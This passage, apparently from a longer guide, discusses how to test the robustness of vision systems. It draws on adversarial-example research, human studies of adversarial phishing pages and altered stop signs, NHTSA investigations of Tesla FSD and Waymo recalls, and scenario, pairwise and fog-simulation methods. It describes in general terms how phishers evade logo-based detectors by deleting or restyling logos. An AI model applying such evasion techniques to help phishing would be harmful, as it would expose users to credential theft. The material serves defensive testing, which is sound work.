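Robustness to small perturbations does not establish robustness to a wider set of changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model with the best defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed the background but left each digit and a narrow margin around it intact, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and half the time they needed at most six attempts to cause an error. Anyone can see the line and still read the digit. The model's designers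 had not tried to defend against such changes, and the results did not surprise Gilmer and colleagues, but they show that a model can score well against one kind of perturbation without being robust in general.

The inequality also requires the larger set to contain the smaller one. Borji's set does, apart from any small changes that alter the correct answer. So does the set of changes available to someone who uploads images to a content filter, since that person controls every pixel. The set of stickers that a vandal could put on a road sign does not, because no sticker can make a faint, exact adjustment to every pixel in a car's camera image. A failure under pixel changes therefore does not prove that the car's system will fail on the road. It may still be a warning of such failures, but experiments would have to test this.

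The best arguments for limiting tests to small changes apply even when no person sees the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that testers don't have to label the changed inputs if the changes are small, and they know of no easy way to evaluate larger changes automatically. Under Borji's definition, the tester needs the correct answer for every changed input, and often only a person can supply it. A tester who allows larger changes because nobody is watching the system may therefore need people to label the results. Serban and colleagues add that small changes also occur without an attacker, for example when a sensor wears or when sales in a region shift slightly, and a model ought to cope with them. A tester with an unattended system can keep the limit for either of these reasons, but should state that reason and not claim that attackers have to stay within the limit.

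### Distance and perception

A tester who wants imperceptible changes cannot get them simply by limiting the distance between the original and altered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture by one pixel. People would hardly notice the shift, but it is large by the usual distance measures.

If the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 672 numbers change from 1 to 0.

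| Distance | Size of the one-pixel shift | Customary ImageNet budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 672 | 40 |
| L2 | 25.9 | 3.0 |
| L∞ | 1 | 4/255, or about 0.016 |

The shift exceeds the budgets by factors of about 17, 9 and 64. Slight camera movement produces it all the time, and no ordinary viewer would object to it.

The opposite error is also possible. Borji notes that removing a few important edges, or changing a single pixel, can alter what people see while barely increasing the distance. Suppose a picture of the same size shows a white cheque with a black decimal point two pixels large. Erasing the point changes six numbers by 1 each, for an L1 distance of 6 and an L2 distance of about 2.4. Both distances are within the budgets, but the cheque now shows a different amount. The budget doesn't guarantee here that the picture looks the same or that the old label is still correct, so anyone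 testing a system that reads fine print needs to check labels even after small changes.

What people notice also depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have any motive to look for differences, as Gilmer and colleagues mention. The only way to find out what people notice is to ask them, and most researchers have not. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes many papers on attacks without distance limits that either don't address image quality or rely on automatic measures of it.

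Fazlija and colleagues showed people the results of six such attacks. Three recolour a photograph, and the other three redraw it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. All 346 participants first passed a test for colour blindness and another on spotting edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and attacked photographs differed by no more than 0.2.

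Alongside the ratings, the table shows how often each attack fooled an image classifier, how often OpenAI's GPT-4o model recognised the attacked pictures as modified, and a combined score from seven automatic measures of image quality (higher is better).

| Attack | Fooled the classifier (%) | People's rating, attacked pictures | People's rating, real pictures | Recognised by GPT-4o (%) | Automatic quality score |
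|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (recolours) | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1 | 16 |
| cAdv (recolours) | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2 | 18 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolours) | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7 | 29 |
| DiffAttack (redraws) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7 | 17 |
| AdvPP (redraws) | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5 | 14 |
| ACA (redraws) | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4 | 11 |

People could tell the attacked pictures from real ones for all six attacks. Even for AdvPP, the hardest to spot, the gap was 1.1 points, more than five times the allowed difference. The automatic measures ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. Natural Color Fool scored best by far, although people found its garish colours the most obvious. GPT-4o came closer to human judgement but missed most of AdvPP's pictures. It is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

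These results are weak evidence about the small perturbations in the standard test, because none of the six attacks had a distance limit. The classifier had also been adversarially trained, so the attacks probably had to change the pictures more. The participants knew that some pictures were fakes and were asked to find them, so a passer-by would presumably notice less.

For a system without observers, comparing the second and third columns matters more than whether people noticed the attacks. The attack people noticed most easily fooled the classifier 92% of the time, while the one they found hardest to see fooled it 8% of the time. Discarding every attack that people could see would have removed the most effective one here. However, six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, and cAdv was almost as conspicuous as Natural Color Fool but much less effective.

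### When the victim sees the input

Some automatic systems protect a person who will see the same input a moment later. A phishing detector, for example, tries to block a fake bank or shop login page, built to collect passwords, before it reaches the user. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe this as a decision in two steps. If the detector lets the page through, the user may still recognise it as fake, so a criminal has to fool both the detector and the user.

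In this real case, which is later than those of Gilmer and colleagues, human perception does restrict the attacker. Still, the altered page only has to look plausible, not indistinguishable from the criminal's earlier, unaltered page, because users do not see the two side by side. If they compare the page with anything, it is with their memory of the real site.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, measured how plausible adversarial phishing pages look to people. They trained a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, then altered pages in four ways until the pages evaded it. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. In two studies with 235 participants each, people rated screenshots as phishing or legitimate. The participants knew the studies were about phishing, so they were probably more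 alert than usual.

Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 62% of the pages that had evaded a detector. Recognition varied widely with the alteration, so the higher average does not by itself show that fooling the machine makes a page more suspicious to people. Participants caught 85% of the pages in which the researchers had inserted spelling mistakes, but only 50% of those with a new background image, 53% of those with a row of extra pictures at the bottom, and 56% of those that displayed the password in plain text. None of the last three differs from ordinary phishing by more than chance could explain. Participants caught 63% of the real pages from the internet.

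A misspelt word alarmed people far more than a new background did, although it changes far fewer pixels. Yuan and colleagues analysed comments on pages with altered backgrounds and found that only 4% mentioned the background. They conclude that users tend to overlook such changes. A tester therefore could not predict which pages will fool users by measuring how much each page has changed.

Draganovic and colleagues studied the same question with people who did not know the study's purpose. They advertised a survey on the "perception" of website content and showed 126 people 20 screenshots, 18 of them real phishing pages that had got past part of a security company's detector. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. A crude imitation of Netflix near the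 end averaged about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women.

The study probably overstates how well such pages fool people in general. Most of the hundreds of pages the company supplied were crude enough to make people suspicious, but the researchers chose a mixture of good and bad ones. They also put the most convincing pages first, so the fall in ratings may partly reflect growing suspicion. Still, in both studies, users were an unreliable second line of defence. Someone testing a phishing detector should count an attack as fully successful only if it also fools users, and should test this on users who are not expecting an attack.

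### When a driver can take over

A driver who supervises a self-driving car has more power than a web user, because the driver can override the system. In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied cars that handle most of the driving but rely on a person to take control when something goes wrong. These cars are not fully automated, so a subtle attack might well have an advantage over an obvious one.

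In a virtual-reality simulator, 89 people rode in a self-driving car towards three junctions. The first had a normal stop sign, the second a dirty one and the third an adversarial one. The car stopped by itself for the first two signs but did not stop for the third. Of the participants, 16% took control before the dirty sign and 69% before the adversarial one.

Many of the 69% of drivers who took over in time may have reacted to a car that was about to run a stop sign rather than to the alteration, because the car braked for the dirty sign but not for the adversarial one. Participants in a pilot study had been surprised when the car failed to stop. The adversarial sign also always came last. The reason for braking hardly matters for safety, since the driver prevents the accident either way, but it does mean that making the sign look normal may not be enough to keep the driver from stepping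 in. However, almost a third of participants did not take over in time, even in a short session with no other traffic and nothing else to do.

Ma and colleagues also compared the drivers' behaviour with four measures researchers use to judge how conspicuous an attack is. L1 distance correlated moderately with takeovers (0.43), while the other three measures, including L2, had correlations between −0.18 and 0.13. An attack that projects light onto the sign scored 1.0 on a measure designed to reflect human sensitivity, and three versions of a shadow attack scored between 0.12 and 0.21. Yet 81% of drivers took over before the shadowed signs and only 52% before the illuminated one. Because the 89 participants were spread over eight different signs, each figure comes from few drivers, but the results don't support the idea that a small distance keeps drivers from intervening.

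### Questions to settle before choosing a limit

Before running a test, the tester can answer three questions about the system as it will run in practice to decide whether to use only perturbations that people would not notice.

1. Who sees the input? The answer should cover the physical object as well as the data, and include passers-by, supervisors, intended victims and the staff who read the records. If nobody sees it, the test needs no visibility limit, and the changes need only be valid and within the attacker's power.
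2. When do they see it? A person restricts the attacker only by looking before the harm is done. Serban and colleagues give the example of a bank whose software approves loans. If an employee double-checks every decision, the software can be easy to fool and the bank can still operate it safely. If the employee reads a report a month later, the test should allow visible changes and record how long the errors would last and whether the bank could reverse them.
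3. What can they do, and how often do they do it? A passer-by who cannot stop the car does not protect its passengers. Where somebody can intervene, the tester should measure how often people do so when they are not expecting an attack. If they rarely intervene, visible changes belong in the test. If they usually do, the test can leave out changes that would make them suspicious, but it should still include large changes that people tend to overlook, such as a new background on a login page.

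The answers change when an operator removes a guard or a safety driver. A test that left out visible changes because somebody was watching is then out of date, even though the model is the same.

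## Choosing the changes a system may meet in use

Once a changed input no longer has to stay within a small distance of the original, the tester has far too many changes to choose from. A road sign can fade, lean, ice over, collect stickers or be hidden by a lorry. Engineers who test automated vehicles deal with this by writing scenarios, each of which describes a situation in use, the conditions that can vary and their ranges.

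Two international standards guide this work. ISO 34502 (2022) explains how to use scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with a situation. For example, a camera may be working as designed when low sun turns its picture white. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should reduce the known hazards and look for unknown ones. The standard leaves deliberate attacks to security standards, so testers who must cover both weather and attacks need to use both kinds of standard.

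A scenario list can draw on the system's operating domain, records of incidents, and a threat model.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For a driverless taxi, it might be the streets and freeways of certain cities, by day and night, in any weather except snow. The tester goes through the domain one condition at a time and asks how each could change the model's input. The sun can shine into the camera, spray can cover the lens, and a road crew can move the lanes. The same method works for a phishing detector, whose domain might be login pages in twelve languages on phones and desktop computers.

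A vaguely defined domain gives the tester little help in choosing which changes to test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, this would require the tester to include every kind of weather.

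In the same letter, NHTSA requires Tesla to provide figures a tester would need: how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Where the severity of a condition varies, NHTSA wants it described in physical terms, such as the visibility range, which is more useful than a label such as "heavy fog" because two testers can reproduce it.

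NHTSA leaves ordinary rain and darkness out of its definition of reduced visibility because wipers and headlights can deal with them. That makes sense for an investigation of glare, fog and dust, but a tester should add cases in which the wipers or headlights can't, such as rain with worn wiper blades.

An operator can also narrow the domain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, 2026). A narrower domain removes a scenario only if the operator can tell in time that conditions have moved outside it. Heavy rain can start mid-journey, so the list should still include a car that sets off in dry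 weather and meets a flooded lane.

### Incident records

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, EA26002, concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The crashes show what kinds of camera image a car would have to handle without supervision. They are not evidence of how well it would perform, because FSD is a driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise at all times.

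Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is meant to warn the driver when their view becomes too poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes under review, this function failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. The document opened the current stage of the investigation in March and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

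These crashes suggest that a scenario with bad visibility also needs an object that matters, such as a slow car ahead, because a system can drive through fog on an empty road without revealing any weakness. They also suggest that the scenario needs to run over time, because testers cannot measure a system's delays with a single foggy photograph. NHTSA asks Tesla about two such delays: how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

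NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of its driverless cars entering freeway construction zones. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

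Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The problem recurred, and in November Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and did not always stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes that led to the recall (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

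Road crews placed the signs and cones to be as visible as possible, not to fool these cars. A tester who only added blur or noise to ordinary road pictures would never have produced such a scene.

Incident records are incomplete, and the missing incidents can include severe ones. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, in which case Tesla's automatic reporting system receives nothing. A tester should therefore not drop a scenario just because the records contain no example of it. The records also grow over time. NHTSA began its Tesla investigation in 2024 with four crashes, and by March 2026 it had nine on file and six more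 possible cases to analyse.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer classifies attackers by what they can do, from those who must preserve a given input to those who may submit anything.

*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the threat model for a self-driving car's vision system into six questions and lists possible answers to each. An attacker might want the system to miss every pedestrian, or to register pedestrians as smaller than they are and so misjudge their distance. The change might have to work in one picture, in one kind of weather, or almost everywhere. The attacker might know the whole model or never see its output. They might feed data straight into the model or have to place objects in front of the camera.

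Even if the tester picks only one answer to each question, the lists allow 1,440 combinations. Facts about the system rule out most of them. For example, Assion and colleagues list four ways in which an attack might need to be inconspicuous. Three concern human observers, so if the system has no human observers, only the fourth applies, which is evading detection software.

It is most useful to know what access a stranger has to the system. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. In general, a system either let people submit inputs and see the outputs, or allowed neither. All six attack types in the survey were relevant in practice, but researchers tended to assume that attackers had too much access. In particular, they allowed attackers without knowledge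 of the model more queries than real systems would. An attack like the character search on Jev, which used almost 5,800 queries per input, is therefore less of a concern for many systems.

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so the answers may not represent industry as a whole. This hardly matters for a particular test, because the tester can find out directly how many queries the system accepts from a stranger before a person or an automated control blocks them.

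Threat models also tend to assume more sophisticated attacks than criminals need. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by researchers and practitioners, includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that phishers had got past detectors simply by restyling company names and stretching logos. The hundred pages are enough to justify including stretched logos among the changes to test, but they cannot establish that attackers never use gradients, and a finished page rarely reveals how it was made.

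Ji and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, imitating 270 brands, and used them to evaluate seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. Performance was 20.7% worse than on the curated collections that earlier studies had used. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones. The researchers then went through 6,000 failures by hand and found three main patterns of evasion:

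- Some pages exploited a step in the detector's processing. For example, they had no login form, which some detectors look for.
- Some had logos or layouts that the detector's internal measurements placed close to those of legitimate sites.
- Some used simple edits, such as removing the logo, changing its colour, or writing "facebook" in capitals in a different font.

Ji and colleagues tested these patterns under controlled conditions by altering the logos of 110 popular websites, using both visible edits and perturbations computed from the models. Both kinds of change could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos, so gradient attacks belong on the list too, although deleting a logo takes much less effort.

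This is a good procedure for any system with a large record of failures, but the sample is biased. The researchers started with 15.7 million reported web addresses and could open only 6.1 million, mostly because the servers had shut down or the network failed. Pages that nobody reported never entered the collection, and these may include the most successful ones.

### Attacks that do not call for a robust model

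An attack can belong on the list even if the right response is not a more robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. Such models cost far more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, while many attacks are unlikely or have a cheaper remedy. Cryptographic signatures, for example, can reduce the risk that someone tampers with the training data.

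They support the argument with a break-even calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust model gives up accuracy z. Every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = p × A

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks in 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even without counting what the company pays to train it.

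The answer changes sharply when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the same comparison gives a break-even accuracy of about 86%. Raff and colleagues accept that some attacks do cost more. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, whereas a fraudster may have moved it to a country that will not help recover it.

The attack rate p is also hard to know in advance, especially for an unattended system. An attacker who finds a change that works can keep using it until somebody notices, so a rate that was 1% last month may be 20% today. A low attack rate is therefore less safe to rely on, but other controls can still help. For example, a bank that delays large transfers for a day has a defence that does not depend on the model's accuracy. The tester should keep the attack on the list and use it to check that the delay works.

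### From a description to a test case

A phrase such as "construction zone" is too broad to test. In scenario-based testing, engineers start with a description in words (a functional scenario), give each condition a range (a logical scenario), and choose one value from each range (a concrete scenario). The Bay Area events could lead to the following test, which uses illustrative numbers. A tester would take real ones from road-works manuals, traffic measurements and vehicle logs.

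1. In words: a driverless car on a freeway comes to a lane closed by cones while it is avoiding another hazard.
2. With ranges: the car travels at 70 to 105 km/h; the cones stand 10 to 30 metres apart; the hazard is debris, a slow lorry or a merging car, 20 to 100 metres ahead; it is day, dusk or night; and the car's map either includes the closure or does not.
3. As a single case: the car travels at 95 km/h, the cones are 20 metres apart, a slow lorry is 40 metres ahead, it is night, and the closure is not on the map.

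The tester also has to write down the correct behaviour. Here the car must stay out of the closed lane and avoid hitting the lorry. If the lorry is so close that no car could do both, the tester learns nothing about the system from a failure.

A test plan may well list closed lanes and slow lorries as separate scenarios. A car could pass both tests and still drive between the cones when it meets a slow lorry beside a closed lane. Testers can use ISO 34502 to look for missing conditions by considering separately what can disturb the car's perception, the traffic around it, and its control of its own movement. If this scene takes place at night, darkness affects perception and the lorry affects traffic, but nothing affects control, so testers could add a wet road.

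### Combining conditions

Even a few conditions can produce many test cases. The table gives an illustrative plan for testing whether a car's camera system recognises a stop sign, with six conditions at five levels each, or 15,625 possible combinations.

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare: angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight | 90° | 45° | 20° | 10° | 5° |
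| Dirt: share of the lens covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fading: share of the sign's contrast lost | 0% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Fog: visibility range | 10 km | 1 km | 400 m | 200 m | 100 m |
| Branches: share of the sign hidden | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Distance to the sign | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m |

The ranges should reflect what the car has to do. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so a test of only the first three distances would leave out the most important ones.

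Six conditions with five levels each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If each took ten minutes on a test track, testing them all would take 108 days nonstop. Pairwise testing takes fewer tests because it requires only that every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of every other condition. The six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 375 in total. A single test covers 15 of these, one from each pair, so at least 25 tests are necessary.

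In this case 25 are also enough. The tester chooses two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 4, and computes

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

For each result, the tester takes the remainder after division by 5 and adds 1, which gives the levels of the six conditions in the order of the table. The 25 choices of a and b give the 25 tests. The levels of any two conditions determine a and b, so every pair of levels for those two conditions occurs in exactly one test. The 25 tests take just over four hours in total.

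Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the system fails whenever glare, dirt and fading are all at level 5, because low sun lights up the dirt on the lens and washes out a badly faded sign. That happens in 125 of the 15,625 combinations. Only one of the 25 tests has both glare and dirt at level 5 (a and b are both 4), and in that test fading is at level 4, so the system passes every test. If the failure began at level 4 of each condition, it would affect 1,000 combinations, and that test would detect it.

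The 25 tests cover a fifth (500) of the 2,500 possible combinations of three levels. Covering them all takes 125 tests, or about 21 hours on the track. A faster option is to keep the 25 tests and add three-way combinations where physics or past incidents give reason to expect trouble, such as sun, dirt and faded paint together.

Some combinations also cannot occur. Thick fog usually hides the sun, so a tester may be unable to stage the one test that has both glare and fog at level 5. That test also has fading, branches and distance at level 5. Deleting it would remove 14 other pairs, including some of the hardest, so the tester would have to cover them with replacement tests. In such extreme cases, the tester should check that the image still shows enough of the sign for anyone to recognise it.

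More pairwise tests will not reveal failures that depend on a condition the testers left out, on a value between two tested levels, or on the order of events. For example, a car may fail when it drives out of a dark tunnel into low sun, but not after ten minutes in sunlight. The share of failed tests is also not the failure rate in use, because pairwise testing gives rare and common conditions equal weight.

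### What lists leave out

Testers who build their list of changes from past incidents risk preparing only for failures that have already happened. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp signs, and the company improved their response to closures. In May, cars drove between cones. The November recall came after a software update meant to deal with both problems. Either the update had not fully solved the original problem, or the later closures differed from the earlier ones in some way that mattered. If they differed, a test that only replayed the events of April and May would have missed the danger.

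Tesla's experience is similar. The company began updating its visibility warning the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Before relying on a list, a tester can check for this weakness by building a version from incidents up to a certain date and finding what share of later incidents it already contains. That share is a rough guide to how well the current list will cover new incidents. A list based on the Phoenix events alone would probably have failed this check a month later.

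A list of scenarios is also limited to what its writers can imagine. People who think of phishing as imitation will alter logos and colours but may never think of removing the login form. One remedy is to have two teams write lists independently and compare them. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios that exist, there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing.

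This estimate is probably too low, because two teams of engineers with the same training tend to think of the same things, and the extra overlap makes their lists look more complete than they are. It helps to include people who know the system's surroundings through different work, such as road workers, police officers or fraud investigators. A road worker could have told either team that closures move during the night and that officers sometimes direct traffic by hand.

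## Making realistic changes to images and sensor data

To test a system on a scenario such as "a stop sign in fog with 100 metres of visibility", the tester needs pictures of it. The tester can apply a filter to existing pictures, simulate the physics of fog, use a generative model to redraw the pictures, or take new ones on a foggy day.

| Method | Cost | Control over severity | Repeatability | Source of the correct answer |
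|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Very low | Exact settings, often without a physical unit | Exact, with the same code and random seed | The original label, if the object is still visible |
| Physical simulation | Moderate for fog on photographs, high for a whole virtual street | Physical units, such as visibility in metres | Exact | The original label, or the simulator's own record of the scene |
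| Generative editing | Training a model, then checking its pictures | Loose, through a description or a strength setting | Exact only with the same model and seed | The original label, if the edit left the scene alone |
| Recording | High, with travel, waiting and labelling | None outdoors, though instruments can measure it | Low | People who label each picture |

### Filters

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the best-known set of filters, ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

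- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A program applies each of 15 types of damage at five severities to the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 versions of every image with the original label. The result measures average performance over this fixed set, because no algorithm searches for the version that harms performance most.

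To combine the types into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities of each type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. They then average this ratio over the 15 types and express it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. The error rate on clean pictures fell proportionally much more, from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, so most of the progress on clean pictures had not made models better at withstanding damage.

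The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but the resulting score cannot be used to predict failures. An operator cannot tell from a score of 77 how often a camera system will fail in fog. To estimate that, the operator needs the raw error rate and a measure of how thick the fog was.

### What a severity level measures

ImageNet-C creates fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures. The algorithm does not account for distance, so a car 10 metres away can look as faint as one 200 metres away. "Fog, severity 3" refers to a group of program settings and does not correspond to a measurement that a weather station could report.

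The levels are not comparable with each other. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied filters of this kind to photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and measured how much each level changed them. The table gives some of their results as peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. A lower number means a larger change, and a drop of 10 means the average squared difference between old and new pixel values is ten times as large.

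| Filter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic stretching | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the mildest fog changes a picture about eleven times as much as the strongest JPEG compression. Frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3, and elastic stretching is much milder at level 3 than at level 2. A different measure can reverse the order of fog and compression. On LPIPS, which compares pictures using a neural network's internal signals, the strongest compression scores 0.416 and the mildest fog 0.206, where a higher score means a larger change. Becker and colleagues therefore present such figures as descriptions of the pictures,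 not as predictions of how difficult the pictures will be for a model.

The same level can also mean different things in different software. Two widely used programs both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but their levels don't match, either by eye or by measurement. A test report should name the program and give its actual settings.

Becker and colleagues also classify each kind of damage by where it arises and what it looks like. It can arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, the software that processes and compresses the picture, or the system that transfers it. There are eleven categories of appearance, including noise, blur and occlusion. The cause matters because damage that looks similar can differ in structure, and a detector that works on one kind may fail on another. For example, an out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance, a moving camera smears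 them along its path, and smoothing software often softens the whole picture evenly.

Researchers tested the object detector YOLOv10 on 59 image filters from three sources. Faults modelled on real cameras and their electronics caused abrupt failures that the usual filters represent poorly. This is a good reason to include such faults when testing a system whose video feed nobody watches, because there is no person who might notice the corruption within seconds.

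The classification also suggests the order in which to apply combined effects. Fog comes first, then lens blur, sensor noise and compression. A program that adds noise before blur will smooth away much of the noise, which a real lens cannot do.

### Fog from an equation

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to clear photographs of city streets with the standard optical model:

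I = R · t + L · (1 − t), where t = exp(−β · d)

R is the brightness of a point in the clear picture, L is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The share t of the point's light that reaches the camera falls as the distance d, in metres, or the fog's thickness β increases.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Setting t to 0.05 gives β = 2.996 / visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03, and for an object 50 metres away

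t = exp(−0.02996 × 50) ≈ 0.22

so about 22% of the object's light signal survives. The table gives the share for other distances.

| Distance to the object | Visibility 300 m | Visibility 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 90% | 74% |
| 25 m | 78% | 47% |
| 50 m | 61% | 22% |
| 100 m | 37% | 5% |

Suppose a sign has white letters with a brightness of 0.8 on a background of 0.2, and the fog has a brightness of 0.9. When visibility is 100 metres, the letters seen from 50 metres away have a brightness of 0.88 and the background 0.74. The difference between them falls from 0.6 to 0.13, and both are closer to the brightness of the fog.

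A tester can compare the simulated fog with a reading from a visibility sensor if both use the same definition of visibility. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for marine navigation aids, also gives a convention based on 2% contrast. Under that convention, fog with a visibility of 100 metres would let through only 14% of the signal from 50 metres away.

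The equation needs the distance to every point in the picture, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Sakaridis and colleagues obtained it as follows:

1. Estimate distances by comparing pictures from two cameras side by side. The result has large gaps and errors.
2. Divide the picture into about 2,000 small patches, fit a flat surface to each patch with enough good data, and use the surface of a similar patch to fill in the others.
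3. Compute t for every pixel, and smooth it using the edges in the original photograph as a guide.
4. Estimate the brightness of the fog from the photograph and apply the equation.

Errors in the distances cause visible faults in the fog. *SynFog* (2024), a simulated fog dataset, reports holes and sudden breaks in such pictures. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) describes surface textures that leak into the fog and poorly preserved edges between near and far objects. It reduces both faults by using object outlines that people had already marked in the dataset.

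A tester can avoid faulty distances by rendering the entire street on a computer, because the program then has exact values for every distance. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) did this and judged the fog far more realistic than fog added to photographs with faulty distances. *SynFog* also simulated the camera and included versions of each scene at 600, 300 and 150 metres of visibility. However, the street is now artificial too, so a model may fail because of the rendering and not the fog.

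The simple equation also assumes daylight and evenly spread fog, so it cannot represent headlights shining into a fog bank at night, which a driverless car may well encounter. Only experiments can show whether simulated fog predicts a model's errors in real fog.

### Matching rain and snow to photographs

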